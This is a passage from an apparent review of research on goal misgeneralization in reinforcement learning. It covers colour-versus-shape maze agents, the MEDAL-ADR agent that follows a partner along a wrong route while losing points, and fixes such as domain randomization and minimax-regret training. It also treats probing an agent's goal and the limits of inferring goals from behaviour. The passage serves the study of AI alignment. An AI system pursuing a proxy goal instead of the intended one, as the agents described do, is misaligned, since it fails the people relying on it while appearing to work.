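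Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler maze and found a more basic explanation for this apparent preference for color over shape. The network receives a picture as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line using the green grid alone. In that grid a yellow gem is bright and a red line is dark, so such an agent goes to the gem. But a green line is as bright as the gem, and the agent may then choose the line for its shape.

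Researchers trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training levels. Most of them strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line. When the line was green, many preferred the line, while others preferred the gem. The researchers then trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds and offered them a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, and this choice accounted for 56 percent of the variation in how strongly they preferred the yellow gem to the red line. Much of the apparent color preference therefore came from which color channel an agent used, and the rest remains unexplained. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem.

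The backgrounds probably influenced the result as well. Agents trained on textured backgrounds responded differently to red and green lines, and this difference largely disappeared with black backgrounds. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspect that the textures were unevenly spread over the three grids, which would make one grid more useful for spotting the target. If they are right, the varied backgrounds helped determine what the agents pursued, although nobody chose them for that purpose.

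In rare cases, retraining with another seed can also produce an agent with an unusual preference. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. Robotics researchers often test a single trained policy, as OpenAI did for each median it reported in 2018. Testing one policy's goal gives only limited evidence about the goal of another policy trained the same way.

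Unlike the earlier studies, Brown and Young (2026) found in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* that shape generally mattered more than color. They trained agents in small mazes to reach a particular object, such as a red cross, and then trained copies of them to reach a second object. They placed each of the resulting 108 agents in mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairs that 24 objects can form, and ran 100 trials per pair. Their mazes, image sizes and colors differed from those of the earlier studies, so neither result seems to hold in general.

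The agents' choices were surprisingly orderly, given that they had never been trained to choose between these objects. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, similar to a chess rating. In 90 percent of held-out pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. The agents also kept pursuing features of their first target after training on a second one.

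Brown and Young explain this with a model in which every feature has a value, and an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training on an object raises its value to a fixed level $T$ and divides the increase among its features. Leaving out the possibility that an agent confuses one feature with another, the value $v_i$ of each feature of the target changes according to

$$v_i \leftarrow v_i + \frac{k_i}{\sum_j k_j}\left(T - \sum_j v_j\right)$$

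where $k_i$ is how readily the network learns feature $i$, and the sums run over the target's features. Suppose $T$ is 10, $k$ is 4 for shapes and 1 for colors, and all values start at zero. Training on a red cross gives "cross" a value of 8 and "red" a value of 2. If the agent then trains on a red ring, the ring already has a value of 2 for being red, so only 8 remain to divide. "Ring" gets 6.4 and "red" rises to 3.6. Offered a blue cross and a blue ring, the agent still leans toward the cross, although it last trained on rings. Had it trained only on red rings, "ring" would have reached 8.

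The full model, with 57 fitted parameters, described 298 agents, including some trained with irrelevant objects in view. It also predicted the preferences of agents trained in two stages when fitted only to agents trained in one. But a version that ignored the order of training did nearly as well, so order probably matters less than the example suggests. Each agent came from a single seed, which is a weakness given what Ramanauskas and Şimşek found.

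### The partner who led the wrong way

Shah and colleagues describe a case in which the ambiguity was accidental, unlike in the coin and maze experiments, where researchers created it deliberately. An agent called MEDAL-ADR moves through a simulated 3D landscape and has to visit colored spheres in a repeating order. The order changes between episodes, and the agent isn't told what it is. The agent gains 1 point for each correct sphere and loses 1 for each wrong one, except that the first sphere always earns a point. In training, a partner controlled by a simple program visited the spheres in the correct order, disappearing and reappearing at random. The agent learned to follow the partner and to continue the route from memory after the partner had gone.

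Shah and colleagues then gave the agent a partner that visited the spheres in a bad order. The agent followed the partner anyway and scored far below a policy that moves at random. It received its previous reward as an input at every step, so it always had the information that it was losing points.

The "ADR" in the name stands for automatic domain randomization, which the developers borrowed from Akkaya and colleagues' work on the Rubik's cube. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022) lists the seven settings that ADR controlled. They fill the first six rows of the table below, because the terrain row covers two settings. The ranges are those that training had reached when the team analyzed the agent.

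| Part of the training world | What varied |
|---|---|
| Side length of the landscape | 20 to 26 m |
| Terrain | Height and spacing of the bumps |
| Obstacles to walk around | None to about 25 per 1,000 square meters |
| Obstacles to jump over | Nearly none to about 2 per 1,000 square meters |
| Partner's speed | 9.0 to 13.7 in the simulator's units |
| Partner's chance of appearing or disappearing | 2 to 40 in 1,800 per step |
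| Position and color of the spheres | Drawn at random |
| Correct order of the spheres | Drawn at random |
| Whether the partner's order was correct | Nothing: it always was |

Training varied almost everything except the partner's skill, so it did little to distinguish "visit the spheres in the rewarded order" from "go where the partner goes". The agent could follow a partner even when up to half of the partner's movements were random, although its training partners had never moved randomly. Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023), in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, the journal version of the same work, report that the agent also repeated a wrong route after the partner had left. They call this unsurprising, because the agent had met only near-perfect experts, and propose training with partners of varying quality.

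Automatic domain randomization may even have strengthened the habit of following. The developers measured how much the agent gained from its partner with

$$\text{CT} = \frac{A_{\text{full}} + A_{\text{half}} - 2A_{\text{solo}}}{2E}$$

where $E$ is the partner's score and the three $A$ terms are the agent's scores with the partner present throughout, absent throughout, and present for the first half. An agent that ignores its partner scores about 0, one that only follows scores about 0.75, and one that follows and remembers scores about 1. In a small, flat world without automatic domain randomization, the agent first learned to follow, then to remember, and finally to work out the order by trying spheres itself. At that last stage it no longer needed the partner, and the measure fell back toward 0.

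MEDAL-ADR's developers wanted to study imitation, so they widened a randomization range when a measure of the agent's imitation, rather than its score, rose above 0.85, and narrowed it when that measure fell below 0.75. The worlds kept getting harder before the agent could learn to manage alone. Akkaya and colleagues hypothesized that very diverse training makes a policy with memory learn to adapt to each new world. MEDAL-ADR did adapt within each episode, but it did so by copying its partner, which worked in every world it had trained in.

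It is debatable whether this counts as a wrong goal or a missing skill. Shah and colleagues' definition requires that the agent be able to achieve the intended goal in the new situation, or learn to do so quickly. MEDAL-ADR can't solve the task alone, so following may be the best strategy it knows. But following a bad partner was worse than doing nothing. Agents trained without any partner learned to avoid the spheres, which earns 0, and an agent pursuing reward could have done the same. The training also included an extra term for predicting the partner's position. Without it, the agent treated the partner as noise and scored nothing, so the designers had already pushed the network toward attending to the partner.

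### Looking for the goal inside the network

Bhoopchand and colleagues also examined MEDAL-ADR's 512-value memory and found one neuron that was active whenever the agent was inside a sphere, whether or not it had just earned a point. According to the 2022 version of the paper, this neuron responded less strongly when the agent was alone and lost a point by entering a wrong sphere, but the penalty did not weaken the response when a partner was present. This fits the idea that the partner's behavior influenced the agent more than the reward reading did, but it is a correlation seen in a few example episodes.

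They also trained a probe to tell from the agent's memory whether the partner was visible, and used it to identify a few "social neurons". The probe could still tell after every other neuron's value was replaced with random numbers. This shows that the social neurons carry information about the partner, but the intervention changed only the probe's input, not the agent's behavior. To test the agent's goal, researchers would have to change its behavior. For example, they could hold the social neurons at their "no partner" values while a misleading partner was in view, and see whether the agent stopped following. If it did, they would still have to rule out the possibility that they had only hidden the partner from it.

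### How much variation is enough

Like policies trained on randomized images, these agents learned to cope with what varied. The CoinRun agents handled new layouts, and MEDAL-ADR handled new terrain. Variation can also affect which goal an agent learns, but only if it sometimes makes the intended goal and a rival goal require different actions. Changing the background in CoinRun never does this, because the coin is still at the right-hand end.

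Randomizing appearance can sometimes separate goals that fit the same training experience, and the choice of what to vary determines which goal still fits. If the target line in the maze had appeared in every color, "go to yellow things" would have failed in training and the agents would have had to use shape. Dai and colleagues' arms, which learned to reach for a ball that was always red, might likewise have been less confused by red cubes if the ball's color had varied. But if the designer had wanted the agents to collect yellow things, randomizing the color would have taught them the wrong goal.

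There is a good case that the problem of agents learning the wrong goal is manageable. Making the intended goal unambiguous in 2 percent of CoinRun levels was enough for a large improvement. Shah and colleagues found that if the coin was placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training, their agent learned to find coins anywhere in the level. They got a similar result in a small grid world where agents earned points for apples, lost points when monsters caught them, and could pick up shields. Agents trained on runs of 25 steps, when monsters were nearly always around, kept collecting shields in longer runs after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on runs of 100 steps behaved almost exactly like agents trained on the full 200.

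In a simulator, engineers can move a target, add a decoy, run longer episodes or give a partner the wrong route without building anything. OpenAI's robot hands already received a new target orientation after every success, which ruled out a goal such as always turning the red face up.

It is hard to know which rival goals to separate. Shah and colleagues point out that many features of any training environment stay fixed, and that researchers often miss the relevant ones even in image classification. The MEDAL-ADR study, which was about imitation, randomized seven settings but not the quality of the partner. However, Shah and colleagues acknowledge that many of their examples were designed to go wrong, so the examples give little indication of how often goal misgeneralization happens in practice.

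A different way of choosing training levels might reduce the reliance on foresight. Ordinary domain randomization maximizes average reward, and an agent that always misses the coin when it isn't at the end still averages 9.8 points out of 10 if the coin moves in 2 percent of levels. If training stops within 3 percent of the best possible score, it may well produce this agent. The alternative is to minimize the largest regret, which is the gap between the best reward possible in a world and the reward the policy gets there:

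$$\min_{\pi}\; \max_{m} \left[\, \max_{\pi'} J^{(m)}(\pi') - J^{(m)}(\pi) \,\right]$$

The agent that runs to the end has a worst-case regret of 10 and the agent that goes to the coin has a worst-case regret of 0, no matter how rarely the coin moves. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralization can survive training that approximately maximizes average reward, but not training that approximately minimizes the worst-case expected regret. In randomly generated grid worlds, plain domain randomization produced misgeneralization. Existing methods that choose levels by regret were more robust, although they didn't always find the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. These methods still need a simulator that can produce levels that distinguish the two goals. If it can only put the coin at the end, both agents have a regret of 0 on every level.

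### What watching an agent can reveal

If training leaves the goal open, one could try to infer it from the agent's behavior. Shah and colleagues give a small example of how this goes wrong. An assistant program watches Alice choose flights and looks for preferences that explain her choices. She first picks a nonstop night flight priced at 7 over a one-stop night flight at 4 and a one-stop day flight at 8, then a nonstop night flight at 8 over a one-stop night flight at 5 and a one-stop day flight at 7. Alice dislikes stops most of all, but she also dislikes high prices and night flights. Her choices are just as consistent with liking high prices and night flights, because both times she picked the only nonstop flight. An assistant that infers those preferences will later book her an expensive night flight.

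Langosco and colleagues connect this to a known distinction between harmless and harmful ambiguity in work on inferring rewards from behavior. Doubling the strength of all of a person's preferences would never change their choices, so not knowing that strength is harmless. Ambiguity is harmful when two goals both fit the choices observed so far but would lead to different choices in other situations.

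The researchers also tested a method for deciding whether a policy has a goal at all. It compares the probability of the policy's path if the policy were heading for one of a list of possible destinations with the path's probability if the policy were following a fixed reaction to whatever was in front of it. In a 20 by 20 grid, one policy went to the target's old position after the target had moved. The negative logarithms of the two probabilities were 14.1 for heading for a destination and 30 for a fixed reaction, so the path was about eight million times more probable if the policy was heading for a destination. For a policy that got lost when its starting point changed, the figures were 72 and 69, slightly favoring the fixed reaction. The method can therefore distinguish a wrong goal from a loss of skill. But the researchers have to supply the list of possible goals, the calculation quickly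 becomes unmanageable in larger environments, and the method cannot separate two goals that would produce the same path.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) turns this into mathematical bounds for agents that act on an internal model of the world. One of its proofs constructs an alternative model that matches everything observed, but gives the most extreme answers possible about situations that didn't occur. Leaving out the agent's decision and the context, the reasoning gives

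$$P(z)\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid z] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[Y_z] \;\le\; P(z)\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid z] + 1 - P(z)$$

Here $Y$ is an outcome between 0 and 1, $P(z)$ is how often circumstance $z$ arose on its own, and $Y_z$ is the outcome if someone brings about $z$ every time.

Suppose an object stood on the right in 20 percent of the observed runs, and the agent reached for it there and always succeeded. If somebody now puts the object on the right in every run, the agent's expected success from reaching right could be anywhere from 0.2 to 1. Its model has to predict success in the 20 percent of runs where the object would have been there anyway, but it could predict failure in the others because of something else about those runs. If the agent expects 0.5 from staying still, its past behavior doesn't determine whether it will reach. If the object had never stood on the right, the observations wouldn't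 narrow the range at all, and it would run from 0 to 1.

Random placement is the standard way to close this kind of gap. If a coin toss decides where the object stands, its position can't be correlated with any hidden difference between runs, so success in the runs with the object on the right is a fair guide to how the agent would do with it there in every run. The agent's model must also treat the placement as random, which training in a randomized simulator encourages but doesn't guarantee. The gap closes only for positions the coin toss could produce.
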